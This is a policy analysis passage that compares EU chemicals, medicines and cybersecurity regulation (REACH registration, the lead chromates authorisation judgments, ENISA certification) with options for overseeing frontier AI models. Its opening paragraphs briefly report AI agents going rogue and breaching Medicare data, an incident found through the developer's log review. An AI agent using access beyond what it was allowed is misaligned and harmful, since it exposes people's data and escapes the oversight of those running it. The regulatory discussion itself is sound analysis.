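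Medicines regulators use the reporting odds ratio because they don't know how many people take a drug. When an AI model runs on the developer's servers, the developer knows how many tasks its agents have carried out. An authority that received these figures could calculate break-ins per million tasks directly and compare one version with the next. Developers don't have to publish such figures, and nobody has them for downloaded models.

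The lack of independent reporters will be the hardest to make up for. Doctors can notice that patients have fallen ill whether or not the drug company tells them. At the Australian inquiry, by contrast, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The developer's employees are best placed to witness such incidents. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel at the AI Office, which opened one in November 2025.

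Developers' logs could partly replace the reports that doctors provide for drugs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, which no drug company can do for patients who never reported a reaction. An authority could require developers to keep their agents' logs and let outside investigators examine random samples. That would raise problems of privacy and cost (OpenAI says its own review costs more than $500,000 a day), but the authority would no longer depend on the developer to choose what to report.

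## The ECHA design: registration by the company, evaluation by sampling

ECHA supervises far more products than EASA or EMA, too many to examine each one before sale. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, companies collect safety data on their own substances, send it to ECHA and can usually start selling within weeks. ECHA later checks some files in depth. The AI Act is closer to this design than to EASA's or EMA's, because it doesn't make frontier developers wait for approval either.

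### No data, no market

Before REACH took effect in 2007, EU law required safety tests mainly for chemicals that came onto the market after 1981. About 100,000 older ones stayed on sale, often with very little data, and public authorities had to show that one was dangerous before they could act. REACH moved this burden to companies. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year must gather information on its properties and uses, and assess and manage the risks (Stoykova, 2025, *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*). It can't legally sell the substance without registering it, a principle known as "no data, no market". Some materials are exempt, including polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics.

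The amount of data depends on the company's annual volume. There are four tonnage bands, and the requirements are cumulative, as HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* sets out for the British version of REACH. These are some of the tests that each band adds:

| Tonnes per year | Examples of added data |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin irritation, a bacterial test for mutations, short-term harm to water fleas |
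| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, a first screening for harm to reproduction, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, effects on unborn animals, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | A fuller study of reproduction, effects on unborn animals of a second species, in some cases a cancer study |

At ten tonnes or more, the company must also write a chemical safety report. If the substance is hazardous, the company must estimate in the report how much of it will reach people and the environment, and explain how users should keep that amount at a safe level.

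Several companies often sell the same substance, so REACH makes them register it jointly. One lead company submits the shared data, and the others add their own details, such as their tonnage. They must share existing animal studies instead of repeating them, and divide the costs fairly. After 12 years, newcomers can rely on a registered study for free. A company may submit data separately if, for example, it disagrees with the lead company's choice of studies. ECHA examined 13 of these separate dossiers in 2025 and found almost all non-compliant, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*.

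ECHA has three weeks to check whether a new registration is complete. Software does much of the checking, and staff review the parts it can't check. Article 20 of REACH expressly excludes any assessment of the quality or adequacy of the data, so a poor study usually can't keep a substance off the market, though a missing one can. If ECHA raises no objection in that time, the company can start production or imports.

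### How ECHA evaluates what it receives

Companies need permission for the longest and most expensive animal tests, which begin to apply when a company makes or imports 100 tonnes of a substance per year. They send ECHA a testing proposal, and the agency examines every proposal it receives (*Dossier Evaluation*, 2023). It can accept the proposal, change it, ask for additional tests or reject it. The main purpose is to avoid unnecessary animal testing, but the review also means a public authority looks at the design of a major study before the company runs it.

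For other data, ECHA relies on compliance checks of selected dossiers. The Chemical Industries Association's *What is dossier evaluation?* explains that ECHA picks some at random and others because of a concern. If the data falls short, ECHA drafts a decision that lists the missing information and sets a deadline. The company can comment, and member states can propose amendments. If the member states' representatives agree unanimously, ECHA adopts a binding decision. Otherwise the matter goes to the Commission. A new animal study may take years, and the company can normally keep selling the substance in the meantime. If the company ignores the deadline, ECHA notifies the national authority, which is responsible for enforcement.

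REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The European Commission (2020) raised the minimum to 20%, to be met by 2023 for substances at 100 tonnes or more and by 2027 for the lower bands. ECHA estimated that this would cover about 30% of all registered substances and said it would have to move or hire staff to do it.

National authorities carry out substance evaluations in response to a suspected danger, not gaps in a dossier. According to Ireland's HSA, they look at all the registrations of a substance together, whatever the tonnage. They can also have ECHA demand information beyond the standard list, for instance to find out whether a solvent that passed the usual tests disrupts hormones.

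### How good the data proved to be

Companies' safety data turned out to be rather poor. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) screened more than 1,800 dossiers for substances in the top tonnage band, which covers the most heavily used chemicals in Europe and has the strictest data requirements. It reported in 2015 that over half of the dossiers failed at least one requirement. It couldn't classify many other entries because the companies had given reasons for skipping the standard test, such as data on a similar chemical. In 2018, after examining those reasons more closely, it put the share of non-compliant data at roughly a third.

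ECHA's own checks gave similar or worse results. The European Commission (2019) said that industry had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers and that about a third of those ECHA had checked did not meet the requirements. In 2020, according to CIRS Group's *2020 compliance check results*, ECHA made 271 checks and drafted requests for more data after 240 of them. But ECHA had deliberately looked for dossiers with gaps, so the BfR reviews are a better guide to the typical dossier. A failed check means that the company hasn't supplied the data needed to tell whether the chemical is dangerous.

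The higher minimum led to more checking. JD Supra reports that by the end of 2023 ECHA had checked about 15,000 registrations, or 21% of all full registrations. One check can cover many registrations, because companies share a dossier. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026) reports that ECHA adopted 1,198 decisions between 2021 and 2025, containing 6,693 requests for information, or between five and six per decision.

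In 2025 ECHA made 214 compliance checks, down from 313 in 2024, covering nearly 1,200 registrations and 196 substances (Bergeson & Campbell, *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*). ECHA's five-year report of June 2026 found that dossiers had improved, but SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that companies still fail to update their registrations on time. Many substances have still not been fully evaluated, almost two decades after REACH took effect.

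### A shelved revision and a shared database

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020. It was supposed to improve the dossiers, simplify the procedures for restricting chemicals and tighten control of imports. The Commission's internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not put the proposal forward. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that chemical industry groups welcomed the decision and civil-society groups opposed it.

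The Commission plans to change REACH's technical annexes instead, which needs the approval of member states' experts but no new law. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission could still require more data on low-tonnage substances this way, but it appears to have dropped the registration of polymers. In September, El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) quoted the environmental campaigner Carlos de Prada as saying that it can take more than ten years to restrict a dangerous substance after it is first identified.

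Imports are a large gap in registration. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) cites an enforcement project in which inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. The "no data, no market" rule evidently depends on border checks.

The EU has made more progress on sharing the data it already has. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets up a common data platform, run by ECHA, for information on chemicals that is now scattered among five EU agencies and the Commission. Authorities will see everything on the platform, and the public will see everything except confidential business data. The platform will also have a database of study notifications, in which companies record the safety studies they commission for regulatory purposes,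 so that authorities can notice when a company started a study and never submitted the results.

### The case for an ECHA-style system for AI

Most proposals for licensing AI concentrate on a few very large models. A REACH for AI would cover every general-purpose model above a low threshold and require more evidence for larger ones. Developers would pay for the tests, and the authority's few experts would spend their time on the files that look weakest. No model would have to wait for a committee. If a model unexpectedly proved dangerous, the authority would already know who made it and what the developer had tested.

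*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, makes part of this case and cites REACH as a precedent. It proposes national registries in which developers would have to register frontier models before releasing them. Each entry would include the model's size, training compute, training data, security measures and any safety test results, and developers would confirm or update it twice a year. Business customers would have to verify that a model is registered before using it, so a developer that didn't register would lose sales as well as risk a fine. That could help with models from abroad, which can't be checked at the border as chemicals are.

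The proposed registry is much lighter than REACH, however. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report mainly what they already know, and they reject licensing and mandatory standards for now because the methods for testing AI are immature. REACH makes companies produce data they would not otherwise have, often at considerable cost. The AI Act is in between, since it requires evaluations but has no list of standard tests that grows with the size of the model.

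A fixed list can also keep poor tests in use. Stoykova argues that REACH still relies on animal tests that became standard decades ago without proper validation, and that authorities are reluctant to accept newer methods. Six of the most common tests have given different results when repeated. AI tests go out of date much faster than animal tests, so an agency would need the power to change the list itself, without waiting for the Commission and the member states to amend an annex.

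Leigh Dodds's *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), a blog post that Dodds calls a thought experiment, focuses more on how chemical companies cooperate. Dodds suggests that developers of certain applications, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, could register their systems, test them by agreed protocols and share data and costs. Other companies might also be able to reuse the trained models after a period.

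Sharing would work less well for frontier models. Two companies that sell the same solvent can share one toxicity study, but language models differ from each other, so testing one reveals little about another. Developers could still share the cost of building good tests, which is high for subjects such as biological weapons. Dodds's idea of eventually opening the trained models to others would not suit models that are restricted because of what they can do.

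Two other parts of the chemicals system, the minimum checking rate and the database of study notifications, look easier to copy. The AI Office has no duty to examine any particular share of models, so a busy or cautious Office could go for years without examining one. A similar database would require developers to record each safety evaluation before running it, so they couldn't quietly drop one that went badly.

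### Tonnes and floating-point operations

REACH uses tonnage to decide how much evidence a company must provide, and the AI Act uses training compute in much the same way. Both are easy to measure before anyone knows how dangerous the product is. The Act also has a rough version of REACH's tonnage bands. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a guide to which models count as general-purpose, and heavier duties begin at 10^25.

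But tonnage and training compute are proxies for different things. The risk from a chemical depends on how toxic it is and how much of it reaches people. Tonnage is a rough guide to the amount but not to toxicity, which is why REACH requires tests. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, but doesn't show how many people will use it or for what. The closest equivalent of tonnage for AI would be the amount of use, such as the number of tasks a model carries out each month. By analogy with REACH, an AI law could base its requirements on both compute and use, so that the developer of a mid-sized model would have to provide more evidence once millions of people relied on it. High compute would still have to trigger requirements on its own, because a very capable model can do serious damage before it has many users.

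McKernon and colleagues would ideally classify models by testing their capabilities, but they considered the tests of 2024 inadequate. They recommend three proxies, each with its own threshold: compute, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and the amount of training data. These are closely connected. A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

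where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the AI Act's threshold. Separate thresholds for size and data could catch such a model. They would not catch a small model that has learned from the outputs of a larger one, or one that gets better results because it spends longer on each answer. The authors also want lower thresholds for models built for dangerous fields such as biotechnology.

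Any numerical threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Some companies have lowered their tonnage band after receiving a draft demand from ECHA for more data. Since 2022, ECHA may take such changes into account until it sends the final decision, but the company has to prove its actual volume (ECHA, *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation*, 2022). An AI developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could similarly have to produce its computing records.

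### Are there enough frontier models to sample?

ECHA checks only a sample because it has tens of thousands of substances to deal with. There are far fewer frontier models. If each of the roughly ten leading developers released three major models a year, the AI Office would receive about 30 reports. If it checked 20% of them, it would leave 24 unread, possibly including the report on the most dangerous model of the year.

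Random checks also deter large chemical companies better than they would deter AI developers, because the chemical companies submit more dossiers. If a chemical company has ten poor dossiers and each has a 20% chance of being checked, the chance that none is checked is 0.8^10, or about 11%. For an AI developer with two poor reports, that chance would be 64%. A missed AI risk could also cause harm much more suddenly than most chemicals do.

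British experience suggests that regulators check a larger share of files when they have fewer of them. Britain has had its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, and its regulator, HSE, had only 116 dossiers on new substances to consider. It has checked 44% of them, more than twice the EU's minimum share. An AI authority that received 30 reports a year would have little excuse not to read them all.

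Sampling would still be useful inside each report. A frontier developer may run hundreds of tests and produce millions of pages of logs, which no authority could read in full. After the developer has submitted the results, the authority could pick some of the tests at random and repeat them or examine the raw records. The developer would have to run every test properly because it wouldn't know which ones the authority would choose.

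The ECHA design would also suit the much larger number of models below the frontier, including modified versions of open models. Public platforms host more than a million models, most of them harmless, so it would make no sense to register them all. The authority could require a short registration for models above a modest threshold, check some at random, and look more closely at dangerous fields. It would then have some chance of noticing a small model with an unexpectedly dangerous skill, which it would probably miss if it looked only at the ten largest developers.

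## Authorising the most dangerous substances, and the 2019 lead chromates judgment

Registration lets a company sell almost any chemical once it has supplied the data. For a few dozen of the most dangerous ones, REACH also bans every use that the Commission has not authorised. A company has to justify each use it wants authorised, often by showing that no safer alternative would work. The Commission applied that test rather loosely until Sweden took it to court over two paint pigments. The judges had to decide what an authority should do when the evidence on alternatives is unclear, as it normally would be for frontier AI.

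### From the candidate list to the sunset date

A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, starts the process by proposing a chemical as a substance of very high concern. The proposal must show that the chemical belongs to one of the groups named in REACH, such as substances that cause cancer, harm reproduction, or persist in the environment and build up in living things. If the member states' representatives at ECHA agree unanimously, ECHA puts the substance on its candidate list. If they don't, the Commission decides. Companies can contest the result in court, as several did after ECHA identified melamine in December 2022. Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms ECHA's decision identifying melamine as substance of* reports that the General Court upheld that decision.

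A company that sells a product, such as a raincoat, containing more than 0.1% of a substance on the candidate list must tell its business customers, and any consumer who asks. The candidate list doesn't ban substances. The ban comes with Annex XIV, the list of substances that need authorisation. ECHA recommends the most urgent candidates, and the Commission adds them by regulation after the member states vote. By 2025 the candidate list had about 250 entries and Annex XIV about 60.

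Each entry in Annex XIV has a sunset date, after which nobody may sell or use the substance without an authorisation. Companies that want to continue must apply at least 18 months before that date. If they do, they can continue past the sunset date until the Commission decides. This rule later caused widespread confusion in the lead chromates case.

An application covers particular uses of a substance, such as painting steel bridges. The company submits a chemical safety report and an analysis of alternatives, and usually an economic study. ECHA then holds a public consultation on alternatives, which competitors can join. Its Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) gives an opinion on the risks and how well the company controls them, and its Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) gives an opinion on the benefits and the alternatives. The Commission drafts a decision, and the member states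 vote on it in the REACH Committee.

### Two grounds for saying yes

Article 60 of REACH, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021), gives companies two ways to obtain an authorisation. Under the first, the company shows that it adequately controls the risk. For a substance with a known safe level of exposure, this means keeping people's exposure below that level. If the company shows this, the Commission must grant the authorisation, even if safer substances exist.

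For many carcinogens, scientists can't establish a safe level. A company that wants to use one of these must take the second route and show both that the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative substance or technology exists. Even a very profitable use should therefore fail if something safer can replace the substance. The Commission sets a review period for each authorisation, and a company that wants to continue beyond that period must submit a new report in time.

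REACH has a separate procedure, restriction, under which a substance stays legal until the authorities show that it poses an unacceptable risk requiring action across the EU. Doubt about the evidence therefore usually helps the company, whereas in an authorisation it counts against the company. A member state or ECHA writes the proposal, RAC and SEAC assess it, and the Commission adopts a regulation that limits or bans certain uses. The Commission did this in 2018 for D4 and D5, two silicones found in shampoos and similar products, and opponents then asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation.

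### Yellow and red paint

Lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red are bright, durable pigments used on road markings, cranes, warning signs and steel bridges. They can cause cancer and harm reproduction, and the Commission gave them a sunset date of 21 May 2015. DCC Maastricht, which represented the Canadian manufacturer Dominion Colour Corporation in the EU, was the only applicant for authorisation. It applied for six uses of each pigment on 19 November 2013, two days before the application deadline.

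RAC could find no safe level of exposure, which left only the second route. The committee considered the safety measures appropriate, provided that workers used the respirators and other equipment described in the application. SEAC concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and that the company's customers had no suitable alternatives. It recommended review periods of twelve years for four of the uses, and seven years for road marking and professional painting.

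Other manufacturers had contradicted this in the public consultation, saying that they already sold alternatives. In the REACH Committee, two member states and Norway reported that nobody used the pigments for yellow road markings on their territory, and one of those countries had banned this use 20 years earlier. Twenty-three member states still voted for the authorisation, while three, including Sweden, voted against and two abstained.

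The Commission also had doubts about the evidence on alternatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016* (2016) refers to "difficulties in fully ascertaining the lack of technically feasible alternatives" and therefore shortens the review periods to seven and four years. It limits annual sales to 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of the red, and allows them only where no alternative can achieve the performance the product needs. The company's customers had until 30 June 2017 to explain why they still needed them, so the Commission was collecting much of the evidence on alternatives after it had authorised the pigments.

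### The General Court's reasoning

Sweden, supported by Denmark, Finland and the European Parliament, asked the General Court to annul the decision and won on 7 March 2019. Sérafin's case note, *Une interprétation stricte des conditions nécessaires à l'octroi d'une autorisation*, sets out the reasoning.

The applicant has to prove that no suitable alternative exists. But if member states or competitors contradict the applicant's analysis, the Commission must investigate further rather than just judge between the two sides. In the lead chromates case, it had mostly asked the applicant more questions, and the answers did not make clear which uses really had no alternatives. The Commission must also check that a committee's reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant before adopting its opinion.

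If uncertainty about alternatives remains after the assessment, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and the Commission must refuse. The court did not accept that conditions or a shorter review period could make up for gaps in the assessment. It also saw little value in limiting the pigments to cases where customers needed them, because each customer would then have to work out whether an alternative existed.

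A year later, the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) turned the judgment into criteria for applicants. A suitable alternative must be safer than the listed substance, and technically and economically feasible in the EU. It must also be available in practice, which excludes a substance that works only in a laboratory or that nobody can produce in sufficient quantity. If an alternative meets these criteria but the applicant or its customers can't use it, the Commission can still authorise the listed substance. The benefits must outweigh the risk, and the applicant must submit a substitution plan with a timetable for switching.

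### How much uncertainty is too much

The Commission appealed, arguing that the General Court had set an impossible standard because new information can always overturn a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the appeal on 25 February 2021, holding that the General Court had never demanded certainty. The Commission may grant an authorisation if the remaining uncertainties are negligible, but only after examining enough reliable information in detail.

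The Commission also argued that it had not been uncertain. It said that alternatives existed but none performed quite as well as the pigments, and that it had decided to accept no loss of performance. The judges replied that such a rule would itself be unlawful, because REACH aims to replace dangerous substances and almost none would be replaced if a substitute had to match them in every respect.

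This leaves the question of how much worse an alternative may be. ClientEarth's *Lead chromate case & SEAC* (2021), a paper by an environmental law charity, argues for starting from what the finished product must do and documenting each technical requirement with evidence such as legal rules or independent tests. It criticises SEAC for continuing to compare alternatives with the dangerous substance. In one application to use chromium trioxide, SEAC noted that the case against alternatives ultimately relied on how customers wanted the product to look.

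The judgment is hard on small companies. Navin-Jones, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, asks how a small applicant can remove every doubt if member states, large chemical companies and campaigners all insist, wrongly, that an alternative is available to it. The Court of Justice later allowed negligible uncertainties to remain, but this helps only a little. Competitors know the most about alternatives, but they also want to sell them.

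### Almost seven years after the sunset date

The General Court believed that its annulment would stop sales at once. The Commission had told the court that annulment would have this effect. ClientEarth believed it too, and announced in *EU tribunal deems lead chromates authorisation illegal* that the company could no longer sell the pigments in the EU.

The Commission eventually pointed out on appeal that they were all wrong. DCC Maastricht had applied in time, so without a valid decision it could keep selling under the rule that lets applicants continue while they wait. The annulment therefore removed the tonnage limits and the 2019 expiry date for road markings, leaving the company freer to sell than before. To avoid this, the Court of Justice kept the effects of the unlawful authorisation in place until the Commission took a new decision.

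On 17 March 2022, the European Commission's new decision, *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022* (2022), refused permission for four uses. Permission for the other two, road marking and professional painting, had already expired because DCC Maastricht hadn't asked for a review. The Commission didn't weigh the benefits against the risks, because the company's failure to show that there were no alternatives was enough to refuse permission. By then the company had been able to sell the pigments for nearly seven years after the sunset date, and the review period for the four refused uses was due to end about nine weeks later anyway.

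To refuse authorisation, the Commission had to reject SEAC's conclusion. It pointed out that other manufacturers already sold alternatives for the same uses, and that operators in some member states had switched decades ago. The Commission ended up stricter than its expert committee, but only after two court judgments. Separating scientific advice from the final decision, as the EU also does for medicines, may raise the opposite fear, that politicians will be more lenient than the scientists. According to Navin-Jones, the General Court requires the Commission to justify departing from the committee's opinion with reasoning of at least the same scientific level.

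### Chromium trioxide and the return to restriction

Refusals were rare in the early years. Navin-Jones dates the first to February 2019. In 2021 IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, said the Commission had rejected almost none of nearly 200 applications. IPEN sees this as leniency, and the lead chromates case gives that view some support. But the figure leaves out companies that gave up a substance because they didn't expect to get an authorisation, so it doesn't show how much the system achieved.

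The Commission's next defeat concerned chromium trioxide, which companies use mainly for chrome plating. It contains chromium(VI), which causes lung cancer. In December 2020 the Commission authorised several broad uses for a group of suppliers, whose customers could rely on the permission. In the week the lead chromates appeal failed, a parliamentary committee promised to challenge the authorisation (Hunter, 2021, *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission*). On 20 April 2023, at Parliament's request, the Court of Justice annulled it (Agence Europe, *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*). The Commission had again tried to narrow a broad permission by limiting it to cases where customers needed certain properties of the substance.

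Many plating companies now had to apply for authorisation themselves, and ECHA faced a large number of similar applications. In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction instead. ECHA's proposal of April 2025 would ban a group of chromium(VI) substances, except in listed uses that keep workers' exposure and emissions below set limits. One set of limits would replace hundreds of separate decisions. But the authorities would have to justify the rule, and a plating company that met the limits would no longer have to show that it had no safer alternative.

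This reason for abandoning authorisation doesn't apply to frontier AI, because it has so few developers. Restriction still makes sense where a product has no legitimate use worth examining. The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images works roughly this way, since nobody can apply for an exception by showing large benefits.

### A list of dangerous capabilities

The lead chromates judgments do not concern AI, so applying them to frontier models is an inference. An AI law could list dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a non-expert through producing a dangerous virus. Nobody could release a model with a listed capability unless a public authority had authorised it for a particular use. The developer would have to show that the benefits of that use outweighed the risk and that no safer model could be used instead.

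An AI law would have to be careful with the first ground, adequate control, because every developer would say that its safeguards control the risk. If the authority accepted this too easily, it would never consider alternatives. REACH does not allow this ground for chemicals with no known safe level of exposure. An AI law could likewise exclude it for listed capabilities until there is a reliable way to measure how much protection the safeguards give.

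Suppose a developer has a model with the virus capability and applies to sell it for three uses: as a general chatbot, for teaching biology at universities, and for vaccine research in licensed laboratories. The developer also has a safer version, trained without the specialist virology literature. These are the (invented) test results:

| | Full model | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| General biology questions | 91% | 88% |
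| Problems from vaccine laboratories | 75% | 40% |

The authority should refuse the first two uses because the safer version is available and does both jobs, with a loss of three percentage points that most users would hardly notice. It should also reject any objection from the developer that its customers want the best model, as the Court of Justice rejected a similar argument about paint. In its 2022 decision, the Commission accepted a loss of performance unless the applicant showed that it or its customers couldn't make up for it with reasonable effort, and a lecturer can make up for three points by using a textbook.

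Vaccine research is a harder case, because a fall from 75% to 40% is a serious loss. During the consultation, a small company says that its specialised vaccine software, combined with the safer version, solves 70% of the same problems. The developer hasn't tested the combination. Under the General Court's reasoning, the authority can't authorise the full model now and ask for the comparison in six months. It has to either find out whether the claim is true or refuse authorisation. If the combination works but a few laboratories can't yet use it, the authority could authorise the full model for those laboratories alone, with a plan for switching to the combination within a year.

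Conditional authorisation for medicines works in the opposite order, letting a company sell the medicine first and supply the missing study later. The REACH order seems safer for a listed capability, because a developer already earning money from a model has little reason to prove that a safer one would be adequate.

The test would also reward developers for making safer models. After the 2019 judgment, Anne-Marie Vass, an official at the Swedish Chemicals Agency (2019), said companies that are ahead in replacing hazardous substances should benefit. Similarly, a developer that found a cheap way to remove a dangerous skill from a model could submit its results when a competitor applied for authorisation, and perhaps get the application refused. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to reduce risks, but not to show that a safer model would be inadequate.

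### What would count as an alternative?

The example works because the developer has divided the model's use into three jobs. A general-purpose model has thousands of jobs, and whether an older model could do them depends on how they are described. If the job is "helping people to write and do research", many older models can do it, and the authority would have to refuse every new model with a listed capability. If the job is "completing a week of software work without supervision", perhaps only the newest model can do it, and the test would exclude nothing. Developers would choose the second kind of description because they would write the applications.

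For chemicals, ClientEarth's answer is to ask what the finished product needs. That approach would help with business customers. A hospital can say what it needs from a model that summarises patient records, and the authority can test a safer model on that task. It's much less clear what a private subscriber needs from a chatbot. The authority might have to let developers sell models with listed capabilities only for specific jobs, not for use in general chatbots. That would be a much bigger intervention than refusing to authorise two pigments, though it would apply only to models with a capability on the list.

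The test also fails when the danger and the benefit come from the same ability. Buyers don't need a pigment to be toxic, so a manufacturer can look for the same colour without the lead. But a security team buys a model because it can find ways to break into software, and attackers want it for the same reason. No safer model could do that job fully. The authority could still ask whether a safer arrangement could meet the same need, such as giving access only to vetted security teams. REACH already counts technologies as well as substances as alternatives, so this would be a fairly small extension.

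Comparing the risks of two models could also be misleading, since one may look safer only because nobody has tested it as thoroughly. This is a familiar problem in chemical regulation. Manufacturers replaced bisphenol A in till receipts with the closely related bisphenol S, which later turned out to raise similar concerns about hormones. An AI authority would have to run the same tests on the proposed alternative before citing it as a reason to refuse another model.

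The law would also need a rule for models already on sale when the authority lists one of their capabilities. REACH allows sales to continue until the Commission decides, so DCC Maastricht could sell its pigments without authorisation for more than 15 months after the sunset date. A fixed end date would be safer for AI, because a slow decision or a successful lawsuit couldn't then extend the permission to sell.

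## The ENISA design: cybersecurity certificates issued by other bodies

Aircraft makers and drug companies need the approval of an EU institution before they can sell a new product. For the security of digital products, ENISA drafts the EU's testing rules, but private laboratories and national authorities, not ENISA, do the testing and issue the certificates. This design could suit frontier AI, because the EU wouldn't have to gather all the experts it needs in one agency.

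### From a request to a certificate

*Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), usually called the Cybersecurity Act, provides for certification schemes. Each scheme sets the requirements and test methods for one kind of product, service or process, such as cloud computing.

The Commission normally starts by asking ENISA to draft a certification scheme. ENISA sets up a working group of experts from governments, EU bodies and companies, and holds a public consultation. A group of national authorities then gives an opinion, which ENISA must take seriously but doesn't have to follow. The Commission can then adopt the scheme as an implementing act, which needs the backing of a committee of member states but no new law from Parliament and the Council.

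A company that wants a certificate usually applies to a conformity assessment body. National accreditation bodies check that these organisations are competent and independent, and renew their accreditation at least every five years. Each member state also has a cybersecurity certification authority that can audit certifiers and certificate holders, enter their premises and impose penalties. A certificate issued in one member state is valid in all of them.

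Certification is voluntary unless another EU or national law requires it. The Commission must consider at least every two years whether to make any of the schemes compulsory. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Unveils Cybersecurity Overhaul with Proposed Update to Cybersecurity Act* reports that many companies, especially small ones, avoid certification because of the cost.

### Three levels of assurance

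A scheme can offer up to three levels of assurance, depending on how likely an incident is and how much harm it would do:

| Level | Attacks considered | Minimum examination | Who issues the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of the technical documents | A conformity assessment body; some schemes let the company declare compliance itself |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known weaknesses, and tests of the security functions | A conformity assessment body |
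| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same checks, plus penetration testing, in which skilled testers try to break in | A national authority, or a conformity assessment body with its approval or delegation |

Schemes can also require that only public bodies issue certificates at the lower levels. The regulation defines the levels by how thoroughly a product has been examined, not how secure it is. A simple product with a basic certificate may be harder to break into than a complicated one with a high certificate.

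### Common Criteria and the first scheme

The Commission adopted the first scheme, EUCC, in January 2024 as Regulation 2024/482, which has applied since 27 February 2025. EUCC covers hardware and software products, only at the "substantial" and "high" assurance levels. It uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations. According to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, 17 member states already used the standard. The regulation, reproduced by Lexaris, also builds on an older agreement under which European authorities recognised each other's certificates.

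To certify a passport chip, for example, a company first writes a security target, which describes the chip, the attacks it should resist and the functions that protect it. A laboratory studies the design, tests those functions and tries to extract the secret keys. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate covers only the claims in the security target, so a company could leave out an awkward threat. To prevent this, governments and industry groups write protection profiles, which set common requirements for a type of product.

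Laboratories grade an attack by how much effort it takes. The evaluation manual that accompanies the Common Criteria assigns points for the time needed, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. An attack scores 14 points if it takes an expert (6 points) a month (4) with restricted information (3), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0). If that is the easiest attack that works, the product just qualifies for the lowest grade of resistance within EUCC's high level. If public information were enough for the attack, the total would fall to 11, and the product would qualify only for the substantial level.

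Certificate holders must also deal with weaknesses found after certification. They publish a contact address for reports, analyse whether an attacker could exploit a reported weakness, and tell the certification body if it may affect the certificate. If the weakness is real, the holder proposes a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate and can withdraw it.

France's cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates about six weeks after the scheme started. By 24 October 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* listed 112, mostly for chips, smart cards and network equipment. This is a respectable number for twenty months, but many went to companies that had been getting Common Criteria certificates for years.

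The EUCC scheme took 57 months to adopt, according to the European Commission's *evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026), which attributes the delay to complicated approval procedures and unclear responsibilities. ENISA published its finished draft in May 2021, so more than half of that time passed after the drafting. EUCC was also the easy case because it adapted a system that already worked, and a scheme for frontier models would have no such system to build on.

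### The cloud scheme

The Commission asked ENISA for a cloud certification scheme in late 2019, and ENISA published a first draft a year later. The dispute that followed was mostly about who could get a top-level certificate. France wanted to restrict these certificates to providers that foreign governments couldn't force to hand over data. Under a 2018 US law, American courts can order American companies to produce data, even data stored in Europe. Later drafts therefore required top-level providers to keep data in the EU, have their headquarters there and be free from foreign control.

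These conditions would have kept Amazon, Microsoft and Google out of the top level, at least in their usual corporate form. The Netherlands, several other countries and the American companies objected. A March 2024 draft dropped the conditions, which upset French officials and some European cloud companies. The European Commission says the discussions moved from technical to political questions under pressure from foreign governments and industry. Malatras (2025), in slides for ENISA, described the scheme as "close to delivery", but the Commission still hasn't adopted it.

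France's concern was legitimate, since even excellent encryption and access controls can't stop a court from ordering the provider to hand over the data. But a testing laboratory can't resolve it. ENISA's list of EUCC-certified products includes network equipment from ZTE and cameras from Hikvision, two Chinese companies that several governments have restricted on security grounds. The certificates cover the products' technical defences, not whether Beijing could put pressure on the manufacturers.

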